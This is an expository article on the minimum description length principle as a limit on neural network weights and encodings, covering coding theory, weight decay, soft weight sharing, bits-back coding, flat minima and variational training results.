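# Minimum description length as a limit on learned encoders and neural network weights

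## Codes, description length and overfitting

Under the minimum description length principle (MDL), the best explanation of a dataset is the one that allows the shortest message describing both the explanation and the data. The Finnish information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed the principle in 1978. Its main use has been to avoid overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in a dataset along with its real regularities.

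A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets those numbers so that the function's outputs match a collection of examples. Large networks can memorise every example. One remedy is to limit the number of bits needed to describe what the network has learned. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) mentions applying such a limit to the weights or to the encodings, which are the internal vectors a network computes from its inputs. Both limits rest on the same small body of coding theory.

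### Why an outcome of probability p costs −log p bits

Suppose one person wants to send another a sequence of outcomes as 0s and 1s. They agree on a code, which gives each outcome its own string. The sender transmits the strings without gaps, so the receiver has to be able to tell where each one ends. The usual way to ensure this is to choose strings so that none is the beginning of another. For three outcomes, the strings 0, 10 and 11 meet this condition, but 0, 10 and 01 do not, because 01 begins with 0.

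This condition makes short strings scarce. Once 0 stands for some outcome, no other string may start with 0, and half of all strings are gone. A two-digit string removes a quarter of them, and a string of length L removes the fraction 2^−L. These fractions cannot add up to more than one, a limit that coding theorists call the Kraft inequality:

Σ 2^−L(x) ≤ 1

Probabilities obey the same constraint, so code lengths can be converted to probabilities and back. Every such code defines a distribution that gives outcome x the probability 2^−L(x). Conversely, for every distribution P there is a code that uses −log₂ P(x) bits for x, rounded up. An outcome of probability 1/2 takes one bit, an outcome of probability 1/8 takes three, and a one-in-a-thousand event takes about ten. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, calls this correspondence the most important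 observation of the tutorial. The rounding hardly matters, since a code can treat a long sequence as one outcome and round only once. Machine learning papers often use natural logarithms and measure length in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

If the outcomes really do follow P, no code has a shorter average length than the one built from P. A code built for some other distribution Q wastes bits, and the average waste per outcome is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

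KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from Q to P is the average number of extra bits needed to encode samples from P with a code designed for Q. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, a code designed for a fair coin uses 1 bit per toss and the matched code averages 0.469 bits, so the divergence is 0.531 bits. The measure is not symmetric, since encoding a fair coin with the code for the biased one takes 0.737 extra bits per toss. In the work on neural networks, Q is usually a coding prior, which sender and receiver fix in advance, and P is a posterior, which training or the encoder produces.

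### The shortest total message

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, describe the setting that suits supervised learning, where a model has to predict labels from inputs. Alice and Bob both hold the inputs, say a set of photographs. Only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them. With a model that gives label y the probability p(y|x) for input x, the labels cost

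−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ) bits.

This sum is also the cross-entropy loss that classifiers are usually trained to minimise. So as long as Bob has the model, better prediction means a shorter code.

The receiver does not have the model, because Alice fitted it to labels he has not seen. The simplest solution is a two-part code, in which Alice first describes the model H and then uses it to encode the data D, for a total length of L(H) + L(D|H). Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, proposed choosing the model that minimises the description length, and showed that this criterion determines both the number of parameters and their values. According to Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, Rissanen coined the term MDL and introduced the two-part code for such models in that paper. Chris Wallace and David Boulton had published a closely related method,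 minimum message length, ten years before Rissanen's paper.

An example with 1,000 yes-or-no labels shows the trade-off. Without a model, each label takes one bit. If Alice finds a rule that she can state in 100 bits and that gets 90 per cent of the labels right, she and Bob can use a code that gives the rule's prediction a probability of 0.9. Each of the 900 labels the rule gets right then takes 0.152 bits, 137 in all, and each of the 100 it gets wrong takes 3.32 bits, 332 in all. The labels take 469 bits, and the whole message, including the rule, takes 569.

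| What Alice sends | Bits for the rule | Bits for the labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rule with 10 per cent errors | 100 | 469 | 569 |
| Longer rule with 5 per cent errors | 300 | 286 | 586 |
| Rule with 40 per cent errors | 100 | 971 | 1,071 |
| Table of all the labels | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The table of labels makes no errors but saves no bits, because it only restates the labels. The 5 per cent rule is more accurate than the 10 per cent rule but gives a longer total code, because it takes 200 more bits to describe and saves only 183 bits on the labels. With 10,000 labels, the 5 per cent rule would give the shorter total, at 3,164 bits against 4,790 for the 10 per cent rule. A model chosen this way may therefore grow more complex as data accumulates.

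The 100 bits must cover everything Bob needs, including the error rate. Stating exactly how many of the 1,000 labels are exceptions takes about 10 bits. Grünwald points out that this precision is wasteful, and that a parameter estimated from n observations needs only about ½ log₂ n bits, or about 5 here.

If the labels have no pattern, no code helps. There are 2^1000 possible sequences of 1,000 binary labels and far fewer short strings to encode them, so any code can shorten only a fraction below 2^−k of the sequences by more than k bits. If Alice's labels came from coin tosses, her chance of saving more than 20 bits is less than one in a million. Blier and Ollivier prove a version of this for any number of classes and every possible coding procedure, including those that use the inputs. The argument assumes that Alice and Bob fix the code before they see the labels, because afterwards they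 could agree that the single digit 1 means "exactly the sequence that occurred".

### Overfitting

The table of labels is also the clearest case of overfitting, because it gets all 1,000 examples right but gives no help in labeling a new one. A milder case is a polynomial of degree n−1 fitted to n points. It passes through all of them, fitting the random noise in the data, and typically predicts new points from the same source very badly.

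The number of parameters is an unreliable guide to the risk of overfitting. Grünwald recounts an experiment by Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt on two laws from psychophysics, Fechner's and Stevens', that relate a physical quantity, such as light intensity, to its perceived strength. Each law has two free parameters. The experimenters generated many samples of four points from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to each sample. Stevens' law fitted better in 67 per cent of the trials, although it had not produced the data, because it is more flexible.

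The generalization gap measures overfitting directly. It is the average loss on new data minus the average loss on the training data, where the loss is any score for how bad a prediction is:

gap = E[loss on a new example] − (1/n) Σ loss on training example i

The gap between training and test error measures how much the training score overstates the model's performance. If half of all labels are "yes", the table has an error rate of 0 on its own examples and 50 per cent on new ones, a gap of 50 points. For the 100-bit rule, one would hope for roughly 10 per cent on both, because there are few rules that short and it is unlikely that one of them fits 900 labels by luck. The theory of weight codes turns this reasoning into a proof. A small gap does not by itself show that a model is good, since random guessing has no gap either.

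Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, tested whether a description-length penalty prevents overfitting. They took small networks that already solved a language task perfectly, such as matching brackets, and let an evolutionary search alter them to improve their score. On a toy fragment of English, a search with no penalty beyond a cap on size ended with a training code 4.0 per cent shorter than the true grammar gives and a test code 39.4 per cent longer than the best possible. With the common L2 penalty, which punishes large weights, the test code was 21.0 per cent too long. When the score included the length of the network's description, the test code was 2.0 per cent too long.

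The direction of this result is clear and fits the theory. The exact percentages are less reliable, because Abudy and colleagues replaced some zero probabilities with a tiny number. Some networks had given zero probability to strings that then occurred, which makes the code infinitely long. The networks were also very small. Their description length does not vary smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent, the standard way to train networks, could not minimise it.

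### Weights and encodings

One more quantity is necessary before bits can be located inside a network. The entropy H(A) is the average code length of a random quantity A under its best code, and the mutual information between A and B is the amount by which knowing B shortens that code:

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

Mutual information equals the KL divergence from the product of the separate distributions of A and B to their joint distribution, which is the average number of extra bits used when the pair is coded as if A and B were independent. In the running example, if the two labels are equally common and the rule errs equally often on each, its prediction carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about each label. Blier and Ollivier use mutual information as an upper limit on compression, since no model's average saving per label can exceed the mutual information between inputs and labels.

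Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2024), in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*, work with a network in two pieces. The encoder turns an input X into an internal vector Z, the encoding. The decoder turns Z into a prediction of the label:

X → encoder → Z → decoder → predicted label

A classifier for handwritten digits might encode an image of 784 pixels as 30 numbers and then turn those into ten probabilities. Where the encoder ends is partly a choice, since one can cut a network at any layer and call everything before the cut the encoder.

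A learned encoder has two description lengths. The weight description length is the number of bits needed to send someone the trained weights, which happens once, however many inputs the network processes. The encoding description length is the number of bits needed to send the encoding Z of a particular input, which happens again for every input. If the weights take 100 bits and each encoding takes 3, then a thousand inputs need 100 bits for weights and 3,000 for encodings, while a million inputs need the same 100 bits for weights and 3 million for encodings.

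The two counts also have different receivers. Bob in the label game has the inputs but lacks the weights, and once he has the weights he can compute every encoding himself without receiving more bits. The receiver of encodings has the decoder but cannot see the inputs, and the bits measure how much information about each input reaches the decoder. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (2019) distinguishes the two by time, since the weights are functions of past data, the training set, while the encodings of interest are functions of inputs the network has yet to see. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that research on the two kinds of compression has developed separately and has left unclear whether they are aspects of one property or merely share a name.

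### What the principle leaves open

A description length depends on the code used, and the data do not determine which code to use. Abudy and colleagues, for example, encode each weight as a fraction, so 0.1 (1/10) has a short code and 0.02234 (1117/50,000) has a long one. In ordinary binary notation, 0.1 has no exact finite form. Two researchers using different codes can therefore rank the same two networks differently without either making a mistake. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* about the prior over weights, which determines what counts as simple and can be chosen quite arbitrarily.

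Grünwald explains that for a wide variety of model families, almost any fixed code, even a poorly chosen one, will lead to the true model given enough data, if the family contains it. How much data is enough depends on the code, and the result is no longer guaranteed if the code may change with the sample size.

Rissanen's later work removed much of the arbitrariness by using a single code for a whole family of models, with a penalty that grows with the number of different datasets the family can fit. This helps little with large networks. A network that can fit every possible binary labelling of 1,000 examples incurs a penalty of 1,000 bits, which is as many bits as it takes to encode the labels without a model. Compressing the labels therefore requires specifying in advance which weights are more plausible than others.

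The Kolmogorov complexity of a dataset, the length of the shortest computer program that prints it, is an ideal description length that is nearly independent of the choice of code. Changing the programming language changes it by at most a constant that does not depend on the data. This constant matters little for large datasets, but with 1,000 labels, a constant of a few thousand bits would outweigh every difference in the table above. Kolmogorov complexity also cannot be computed. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop.

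Shaw and colleagues prove that codes for the weights of Transformers, the design behind most current language models, can approach this ideal as the networks grow. They also built a trainable objective of this kind and tested it on an algorithmic task. The objective correctly gave a low score to a compact, hand-built solution that generalized well, but standard training methods did not find such a solution from random weights.

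Grünwald treats the preference for short descriptions as a strategy for small samples, not as a claim that simple models are more likely to be true. The strategy can be a good one even when the process behind the data is endlessly complicated. Yang and colleagues note that researchers debate whether it still explains anything about networks with far more weights than training examples.

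## How many bits a network's weights take

In the label game, Alice could write out her 100-bit rule in full. A neural network's rule consists of its weights, which are real numbers with infinitely many digits. Before she can send a network, Alice must decide how many digits of each weight Bob needs and which values should get short strings. The weight description length depends on both choices. The earliest codes addressed only which values get short strings, and later ones also addressed the number of digits.

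### One Gaussian prior gives weight decay

In 1993 Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, started from a very simple code. Alice rounds every weight to a grid with spacing t, say 0.001. As the coding prior she and Bob use a Gaussian, or bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If t is small compared with σ, the probability of a grid point is close to the height of the curve there times the width t:

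P(w) ≈ t · [1 / (σ√(2π))] · exp(−w² / 2σ²)

The code length is minus the logarithm of this probability, which splits into three terms:

−ln P(w) = −ln t + ln(σ√(2π)) + w² / 2σ²

With σ = 1 and t = 0.001, a weight of 0 takes 7.83 nats, a weight of 0.5 takes 7.95 and a weight of 2 takes 9.83. Most of this length comes from the first two terms, which are the same for every weight, so training cannot change them and they don't affect the comparison between networks.

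If the outputs are numbers, Alice also has to send the difference between the network's output y and the correct output d for each training example. A Gaussian code with standard deviation σ_y for these errors gives a squared term in the same way. The whole message then has the length

constant + (1/2σ_y²) Σ (d − y)² + (1/2σ²) Σ w²

This is the squared error plus an L2 penalty on the weights, called weight decay because it pulls each weight towards zero at a rate proportional to its size. Only the ratio of the two variances affects which network minimizes this sum. Hinton and van Camp advise finding that ratio by trial on held-out data, which is also how practitioners set the strength of weight decay.

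### A mixture of Gaussians gives soft weight sharing

A single Gaussian fits the weights of many trained networks poorly. Suppose half the weights lie near 0 and half near 1, with a spread of 0.05 around each value. The best single Gaussian peaks at 0.5, where there are no weights, and needs 7.64 nats per weight on the same grid. A prior with one narrow peak at 0 and another at 1 needs 6.02 nats.

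Nowlan and Hinton (1992), in *Simplifying Neural Networks by Soft Weight-Sharing*, therefore used a mixture of several Gaussians as the prior, with proportions π_j, means μ_j and standard deviations σ_j, and fitted all of these numbers while the network trained. The penalty on the weights becomes

−Σᵢ ln [ Σⱼ πⱼ N(wᵢ; μⱼ, σⱼ²) ]

where N(w; μ, σ²) is the height of the bell curve at w. During training, each weight moves towards the centres of the Gaussians that best account for it, and a narrow Gaussian pulls harder than a broad one. The Gaussians in turn move towards the weights and tighten around them. The weights end up in groups with nearly equal values. Designers of image networks had already forced chosen weights to be equal, and in the soft version the training process finds the groups.

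Nowlan and Hinton reported two tests in *Adaptive Soft Weight Tying using Gaussian Mixtures*. In the first, a network with 101 weights learned from only 100 examples to tell whether a string of ten random binary digits had moved one place to the left or to the right. Without a penalty, the networks got every training example right but only 67.3 per cent of the test examples. Weight elimination, a penalty that shrinks small weights but barely affects large ones, raised the test score to 89.8 per cent, and a penalty based on a mixture of ten Gaussians raised it to 97.1 per cent. The task suited the mixture method, because Nowlan and Hinton chose one where networks that do well repeat a few weight values many times. In the second test, predicting yearly sunspot numbers, the mixture beat weight elimination by a smaller margin, with a relative error of 0.072 against 0.086.

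Bob has to know the mixture before he can decode anything, and its parameters now depend on the data. Hinton and van Camp call this "a funny kind of prior" and ignore the bits needed to send it. That is harmless for a large network but may not be for the shift task, where the network has only 101 weights. Ten Gaussians have 29 free parameters, and at ½ log₂ 101 bits each, they would take about 97 bits, or nearly one bit per weight.

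Ullrich, Meeds and Welling (2017), in *Soft Weight-Sharing for Neural Network Compression*, used the same prior to compress networks. They retrained a small classifier of handwritten digits under a mixture of 17 Gaussians, one of them fixed at zero, and then set each weight to the centre of its Gaussian. The file then needs only a short list of centres and, for each weight, a pointer into the list. The compressed file was 64 times smaller than the original, and accuracy fell from 98.11 to 98.06 per cent. During retraining they multiplied the penalty on the weights by 0.005, so they did not minimise the length of an actual message.

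### One weight can store a whole dataset

Both penalties depend on where a weight lies under the prior, but not on how many of its digits matter. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (Boué, 2019) uses a one-parameter model that fits any dataset to show how serious this omission can be.

The construction writes every data value in binary and joins the digits into one long number. Take the values 0.75, 0.25 and 0.5, which are 0.11, 0.01 and 0.10 in binary. Joined together they give 0.110110, or 0.84375 in decimal. The first two binary digits are the first value. Multiplying by 4 moves the digits two places to the left, to 11.0110, and dropping the whole part leaves 0.0110, which begins with the second value. Multiplying by 16 in the same way uncovers the third. Boué turns this into a smooth formula,

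f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α),

where α is the single parameter, x is the position in the dataset and τ is the number of binary digits per value. With suitable choices of α the formula draws animals, reproduces a recording of the words "Hello world" and generates small colour pictures. It predicts nothing beyond the stored values, because α is just the dataset in another notation.

For 1,000 values of 8 bits each, α needs about 8,000 binary digits, or 2,400 decimal ones. Because α lies between 0 and 1, weight decay with σ = 1 adds at most half a nat for it. The 8,000 bits are in the term −ln t, which the derivation of weight decay discarded as a constant, though it is constant only if every weight has the same grid.

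A common grid also wastes bits in ordinary networks, where some weights can be far off without much effect on the predictions. The grid has to be fine enough for the most sensitive weight, so Alice has to send all the others to the same precision. She could give each weight its own grid, but Hinton and van Camp point out that the number of bits a rounded weight takes does not change smoothly, which makes it hard to minimise during training.

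### Noisy weights and the bits-back argument

Hinton and van Camp instead learn a distribution for each weight. The posterior Q is a Gaussian, and training adjusts its mean and standard deviation. A large standard deviation, or noise level, means that the weight's exact value hardly matters.

The bits-back argument shows that sending a noisy weight takes fewer bits than sending an exact one, even though it means describing two numbers instead of one. Besides the labels, Alice needs a supply of random bits. These can be a second message that she wants to deliver anyway, such as a compressed file, whose bits look random.

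1. Alice trains the network and obtains Q. She builds the code that matches Q on a very fine grid of spacing t and uses it backwards, decoding some of her random bits as though they were a message. The result is a particular weight w, which comes up with probability t·Q(w). This uses −ln t − ln Q(w) nats of her random bits.
2. She sends w to Bob with the code built from the prior P, at a cost of −ln t − ln P(w).
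3. She sends the errors that the network makes on the training labels with exactly this w.
4. Bob decodes w and the errors, and works out the correct labels. He now has the whole training set, so he runs the same training algorithm and obtains the same Q.
5. Bob encodes w with the code built from Q. This gives him the random bits from step 1, which means that he has received Alice's second message too.

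Alice has to subtract the bits of the second message from the cost of sending the weight:

[−ln t − ln P(w)] − [−ln t − ln Q(w)] = ln [Q(w) / P(w)]

The grid spacing cancels, so it can be as fine as she likes. The average over the weights she might have drawn is

∫ Q(w) ln [Q(w) / P(w)] dw = KL(Q‖P)

The weight description length of a noisy network is therefore the KL divergence from the coding prior to the posterior. The same argument gives the description length of noisy encodings.

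Bob has to repeat the training exactly, including any random choices, and Alice must have another message to send. Ullrich and colleagues accept that the scheme is optimal but say it is often impractical, and that engineers get part of the benefit by storing each weight with fewer digits. Work on learning mostly uses the KL divergence as a measure, without transmitting anything.

### The formula for Gaussians

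For a prior with mean μ_p and standard deviation σ_p and a posterior with mean μ_q and standard deviation σ_q, both averages have exact values. Sending the weight costs, apart from −ln t,

ln(σ_p√(2π)) + [σ_q² + (μ_q − μ_p)²] / 2σ_p²

and the returned bits come to ln(σ_q√(2π)) + ½. The difference is

KL(Q‖P) = ln(σ_p / σ_q) + [σ_q² + (μ_q − μ_p)² − σ_p²] / 2σ_p²

Take a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight with mean 0.5, and a grid of 0.001. All costs are averages in nats:

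| Noise in the weight | Sending the weight | Bits returned | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.952 | 3.722 | 4.230 |
| 0.1 | 7.957 | 6.024 | 1.933 |
| 0.5 | 8.077 | 7.634 | 0.443 |
| 1 | 8.452 | 8.327 | 0.125 |

As the noise grows, the number of bits sent barely changes, and the net total falls almost entirely because more bits are returned. The weight takes 1.93 nats at a noise level of 0.1 and 0.44 at 0.5. While the noise is small, halving it adds about ln 2 = 0.69 nats, which is one bit for one more binary digit. If the mean were 0 and the noise level 1, the posterior would equal the prior and the weight would take no bits, because Bob could draw it from the prior himself.

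Weight decay is a special case. If all weights have the same fixed noise, training can change only the term (μ_q − μ_p)² / 2σ_p², which is the squared-weight penalty when the prior has mean 0. Under this formula, Boué's parameter is no longer a short description of the data. To store 1,000 binary labels, it would have to be exact to about 2^−1000, and the term ln(σ_p/σ_q) would then contribute 693 nats, or 1,000 bits, as many as the table of labels takes.

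Noise has a price on the other side of the message, because predictions from a perturbed network have larger errors. The total to be minimised is

E_Q[−ln p(labels | inputs, w)] + KL(Q‖P)

and Hinton and van Camp trained a small network against a total of this kind. The balance between the two terms decides how precise each weight should be. A weight on which many predictions depend gets a small noise level and a high cost, and an unimportant weight drifts towards the prior.

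Hinton and van Camp's posterior treats the weights as independent. If the best noise is correlated, so that an error in one weight tends to cancel an error in another, the formula overestimates how many bits the weights take.

They also combine noise with the mixture prior. The KL divergence then has no simple formula, but it is at most −ln Σⱼ πⱼ exp(−KLⱼ), where KLⱼ is the divergence computed for the j-th Gaussian alone. If a prior has equal peaks of width 0.1 at 0 and 1, a weight with mean 1 and noise 0.1 takes 0.69 nats, which is the one bit Bob needs to know which peak it belongs to.

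### Flat minima

Training usually ends near a minimum, a point in the space of all weights where small changes do not reduce the error. In *Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) proposed looking for minima surrounded by a large connected region in which the error stays nearly the same. Alice can round many of the weights at such a flat minimum and still send a network that works, whereas she has to state them very precisely at a sharp one.

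They measure flatness with a box around the weights. Each weight wᵢ has a tolerance Δwᵢ, the distance it can move before the outputs change noticeably, and the cost of the weights is

B = −Σᵢ log Δwᵢ

Alice can reach this cost, up to a constant, by repeated halving. She starts with the interval of allowed values and keeps the half that contains the weight, sending a 1 or a 0 each time, until every value in the interval is within the tolerance of the weight. For a weight of 0.3 between 0 and 1 with a tolerance of 0.1, she stops after three bits, at the interval from 0.25 to 0.375. With a tolerance of 0.01 she needs seven. In an earlier paper, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber compare their tolerances to the noise levels of Hinton and van Camp. They present not needing a good prior as an advantage of their method, although the interval of allowed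 values acts as a flat prior.

Their algorithm adds B to the training error. They tested it on a classification task with 200 noisy training points, where no method could achieve an error rate below 9.27 per cent. Ten networks trained without a penalty had error rates 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that limit, and ten trained with B had error rates 0 to 0.25 points above it.

### The objection from rescaling

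Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that common measures of flatness can change while a network's predictions stay the same. Their main example uses rectified units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling the input doubles the output. Multiplying all the weights entering a layer of these units by 10 and dividing all the weights leaving it by 10 therefore doesn't change the function the network computes.

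A network with one rectified unit has an incoming weight a and an outgoing weight b. If it is trained to output 1 for the input 1, its squared error is (ab − 1)², so a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 both give zero error. In the steepest direction, the curvature of the error is 4 at the first point and about 200 at the second. The two networks make identical predictions on every input, so they generalize equally well. Dinh and colleagues prove that almost any minimum of a network with rectified units has an equivalent with arbitrarily high curvature. The volume of the surrounding region is no better as a measure. It is infinite for every minimum of such a network, because the valley of equivalent solutions has no end. Changing the coordinates used to describe the weights can also turn a flat minimum into a sharp one.

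Dinh and colleagues note that the KL divergence does not change under a change of coordinates, because the prior and posterior change together. Their objection about coordinates therefore applies to flatness as a substitute for code length, but not to code length itself.

Rescaling is harder to answer, because it moves the network to another point while the prior stays fixed. With a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and a noise level of 0.1 on each weight, the network with a = b = 1 takes 4.6 nats to describe. The rescaled network, with its noise rescaled too, takes 54.1. But Alice may send whichever copy has the shortest description, and one short description is enough to show that the function is simple, however long the descriptions of its other copies are. Achille and Soatto (2017) give a one-way version of this reply in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*.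 They argue that flat minima have low information in the weights, but weights with low information need not lie at flat minima, so there is no conflict with Dinh and colleagues. Their upper limit on the information grows with the size of the weights as well as with the curvature.

Achille and Soatto also use a code that rescaling does not affect. They make the noise proportional to the weight and use a prior that is uniform on a logarithmic scale, so a weight of 10 with noise 1 takes as many bits as a weight of 1 with noise 0.1. This prior does not add up to a finite total over all scales, so it gives differences between code lengths but no absolute length.

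Experiments have not settled how much flatness matters in practice. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports strong empirical and theoretical support for preferring flat minima, but on its synthetic tasks, some sharp models generalize perfectly, as do some flat ones.

### Pricing a network by volume

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, count all the weight settings that give nearly the same predictions, instead of measuring the tolerances around one setting. If W is the bounded space of allowed weights and V(ε) is the volume of settings whose predictions lie within a KL divergence ε of the chosen predictions, the network's code length is log [Vol(W) / V(ε)], so a function that many settings produce gets a short code.

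For n training examples the best tolerance is about 1/n. Urdshals and colleagues prove that the message then exceeds the ideal one, which uses the true distribution of the data, by

λ ln n

plus smaller terms. The number λ, the learning coefficient, measures how fast the volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens. If each of d parameters has its own separate effect on the predictions, λ is d/2, which gives the usual ½ log n per parameter. In networks it is smaller. The network with weights a and b has two parameters, but only their product matters, and λ is ½ instead of 1, both at a = b = 1 and at a = 10, b = 0.1. With 1,000 examples the leading term is 3.5 nats instead of 6.9. The proof assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly, which is unlikely for real data.

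They then tested the idea on Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved at many stages of training, using models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each copy they estimated λ and rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5. Copies with a larger λ needed more rounding levels, and the relation was close to a straight line over a large part of training (R² = 0.98). The fits leave out some copies. A loss increase of 0.5 is also large, since it cuts the probability of the correct next word fragment by about 40 per cent on average. Nobody knows the true λ of models this size, and the estimates depend on the settings used to make them.

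### Parameter count, weight size and sparsity

Three simpler measures of a network's complexity are often used in place of its code length, and each can disagree with it. The number of parameters can understate or overstate complexity. Boué's model has only one parameter but can need 8,000 bits. Blier and Ollivier found that deep networks with very many parameters can compress their training labels even when the message includes the weights.

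A weight's size affects its description length only relative to the prior. In Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's classification task, the penalised networks kept a single hidden unit with a weight of 30 or −30. A weight this large makes the unit act almost like a switch, so its exact value is unimportant. Encoding a weight of 30 takes about 450 nats under a prior with standard deviation 1, but 1.15 nats under a prior with standard deviation 30 and a noise level of 10.

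Many weights in a sparse network are exactly zero, but zeros also take bits to encode. With the standard prior and noise of 0.1, a weight with mean 0 takes 1.81 nats, about four times as much as a weight of 0.5 with noise of 0.5. Nowlan and Hinton's networks for the shift task had no cluster at zero, although their weights had a short code. Zeros take few bits when the prior has a tall peak at zero. In the prior of Ullrich and colleagues, the Gaussian at zero starts with a share of 0.999, so selecting it takes about 0.0014 bits, while selecting any of the other 16 takes 14 bits.

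## Training a network to keep its weight code short

To keep the weight code short, training adjusts the mean and noise level of every weight to minimise the expected code length of the labels plus KL(Q‖P). The KL term has a simple formula for Gaussians. The expected code length of the labels is harder to calculate because it averages the loss over all the weights that Alice might draw, and for most networks that average cannot be calculated exactly.

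### The 1993 experiment

Hinton and van Camp chose a kind of network for which they could calculate it. It had one layer of hidden units, the units between input and output, and its output was a plain weighted sum of theirs. The expected squared error on an example is then

(d − mean of y)² + variance of y

where d is the correct output and y is the noisy output of the network. The input to each hidden unit is a sum of many noisy terms, so they treated it as Gaussian. They then looked up the mean and variance of the unit's output in a table that they had calculated beforehand.

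Hinton and van Camp trained a network to predict the effectiveness of peptide molecules, each described by 128 numbers. They used only 105 molecules for training and 420 for testing. The network had four hidden units and 521 weights, about five for every training molecule. Their coding prior was a mixture of five Gaussians, which adapted to the weights during training. They measured relative error, the squared error on the test molecules divided by the squared error from always guessing the average. A network with a relative error of 1 therefore predicts no better than guessing the average.

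| Method | Relative test error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression, no penalty | 35.6 |
| Network, no penalty | 0.967 |
| Network, weight decay tuned on held-out data | 0.317 |
| Linear regression, penalty tuned on the test data | 0.291 |
| Network, noisy weights with the full KL penalty | 0.286 |

The penalty clearly prevented severe overfitting, but its advantage over weight decay was small and was shown on only one task. The 0.286 figure comes from the run with the shortest total message out of five. The linear model did almost as well, but its penalty was chosen on the test data, which gave it an unfair advantage.

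Applying the full KL penalty from the start of training quickly made all the weights equal and negative, and the network predicted the average for every molecule. Before the weights have learned anything, they do not shorten the code for the errors, so the easiest way to shorten the message is to remove the information in them. Hinton and van Camp found it very hard to escape from this solution later, so they multiplied the penalty by 0.05 at first and raised the factor to 1 in twelve stages, with 100 updates at each.

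The useless network, with a relative error of about 1.0, still had the shortest total description. Hinton and van Camp called this result "a serious embarrassment" for the MDL principle or for their way of describing the weights. The gradual schedule worked because it led training to a network with a longer total description.

A rough calculation gives the longest weight code the useful network could have had. Under Hinton and van Camp's code for the errors, reducing the squared error on 105 molecules to a fraction r saves (105/2) ln(1/r) nats. If the training error fell to the same 0.286 as the test error, the saving would be 66 nats, so the 521 weights could take no more than 0.13 nats each on average without cancelling the saving. Equal weights add almost nothing to the code length, because the prior adapts to their common value and Hinton and van Camp do not count the bits that describe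 the prior.

### Sampling the weights

The exact calculation limited the method to very simple networks. In 2011 Graves, in *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks*, blamed this difficulty for the method's lack of use in the eighteen years since 1993, and replaced the exact average with random samples. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, improved the estimate of the gradients and called their algorithm Bayes by Backprop. With a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and standard deviation σ_p, and with the training data split into B batches, one step goes as follows:

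1. Draw a random number ε from a standard Gaussian for each weight, and set w = μ + σε.
2. Run the network with these weights on one batch and compute the code length of its labels.
3. Use backpropagation, the standard method for finding how the loss changes with each weight, to get a gradient g for every weight.
4. Add the gradient of the KL term, divided by B. The gradient for the mean is g + μ/(Bσ_p²), and the gradient for the noise level is gε + (σ/σ_p² − 1/σ)/B.
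5. Move μ and σ a small step against their gradients, then start again with new noise and the next batch.

Graves divides the KL term by B, the number of batches, because Alice sends the weights once for the whole dataset but sends labels for every batch. Blundell and colleagues found that unequal shares also worked well, with about half of the KL term assigned to the first batch, a quarter to the second and so on.

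The fourth step also determines where the noise level settles. Averaged over many draws, gε equals σ times the curvature of the loss in that weight. If h is the curvature summed over the whole training set, the two forces on σ balance when

1/σ² = h + 1/σ_p²

With a prior standard deviation of σ_p = 1, a weight with curvature 99 settles at a noise standard deviation of 0.1, and one with curvature 9,999 settles at 0.01. A weight that does not affect the loss has zero curvature, so its noise returns to the prior's level of 1. Flat directions of the loss therefore get short codes without a separate measure of flatness.

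Graves estimated the curvature from the squared gradient, which is accurate only if the network's predictions match the data. The version above is correct on average for any network. Blundell and colleagues also replaced the KL formula with ln Q(w) − ln P(w) at the sampled weights, so they could use priors for which the KL divergence has no simple formula.

### What the penalty achieved

Graves trained a network with 139,536 weights to identify phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, in TIMIT, a collection of recorded sentences. The phoneme error rate was 27.1 per cent without a penalty, 27.4 per cent with weight decay and 23.8 per cent with learned noise and the KL term. The penalised network and the labels together took 29 per cent of the bits that the labels needed without a model. The weights took an average of 0.53 bits each, or about 74,000 bits in total, compared with 4.5 million at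 the usual 32 bits per weight.

The noisy network had a slight advantage in the comparison because it had more training data. It did not overfit, so Graves trained it on all 3,696 recordings, but he held out 184 of them from the unpenalised network's training to decide when to stop. He also used the noise levels to choose which weights to delete, removing every weight whose mean was less than half its noise level. After he trained the network again, 22 per cent of the weights remained and the error rate was 23.3 per cent.

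Blundell and colleagues tested their algorithm on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using networks with two layers of 1,200 units:

| Training method | Test error |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.88 per cent |
| Dropout, which switches off random units during training | 1.36 per cent |
| KL term with a single Gaussian prior | 2.04 per cent |
| KL term with a mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian | 1.32 per cent |

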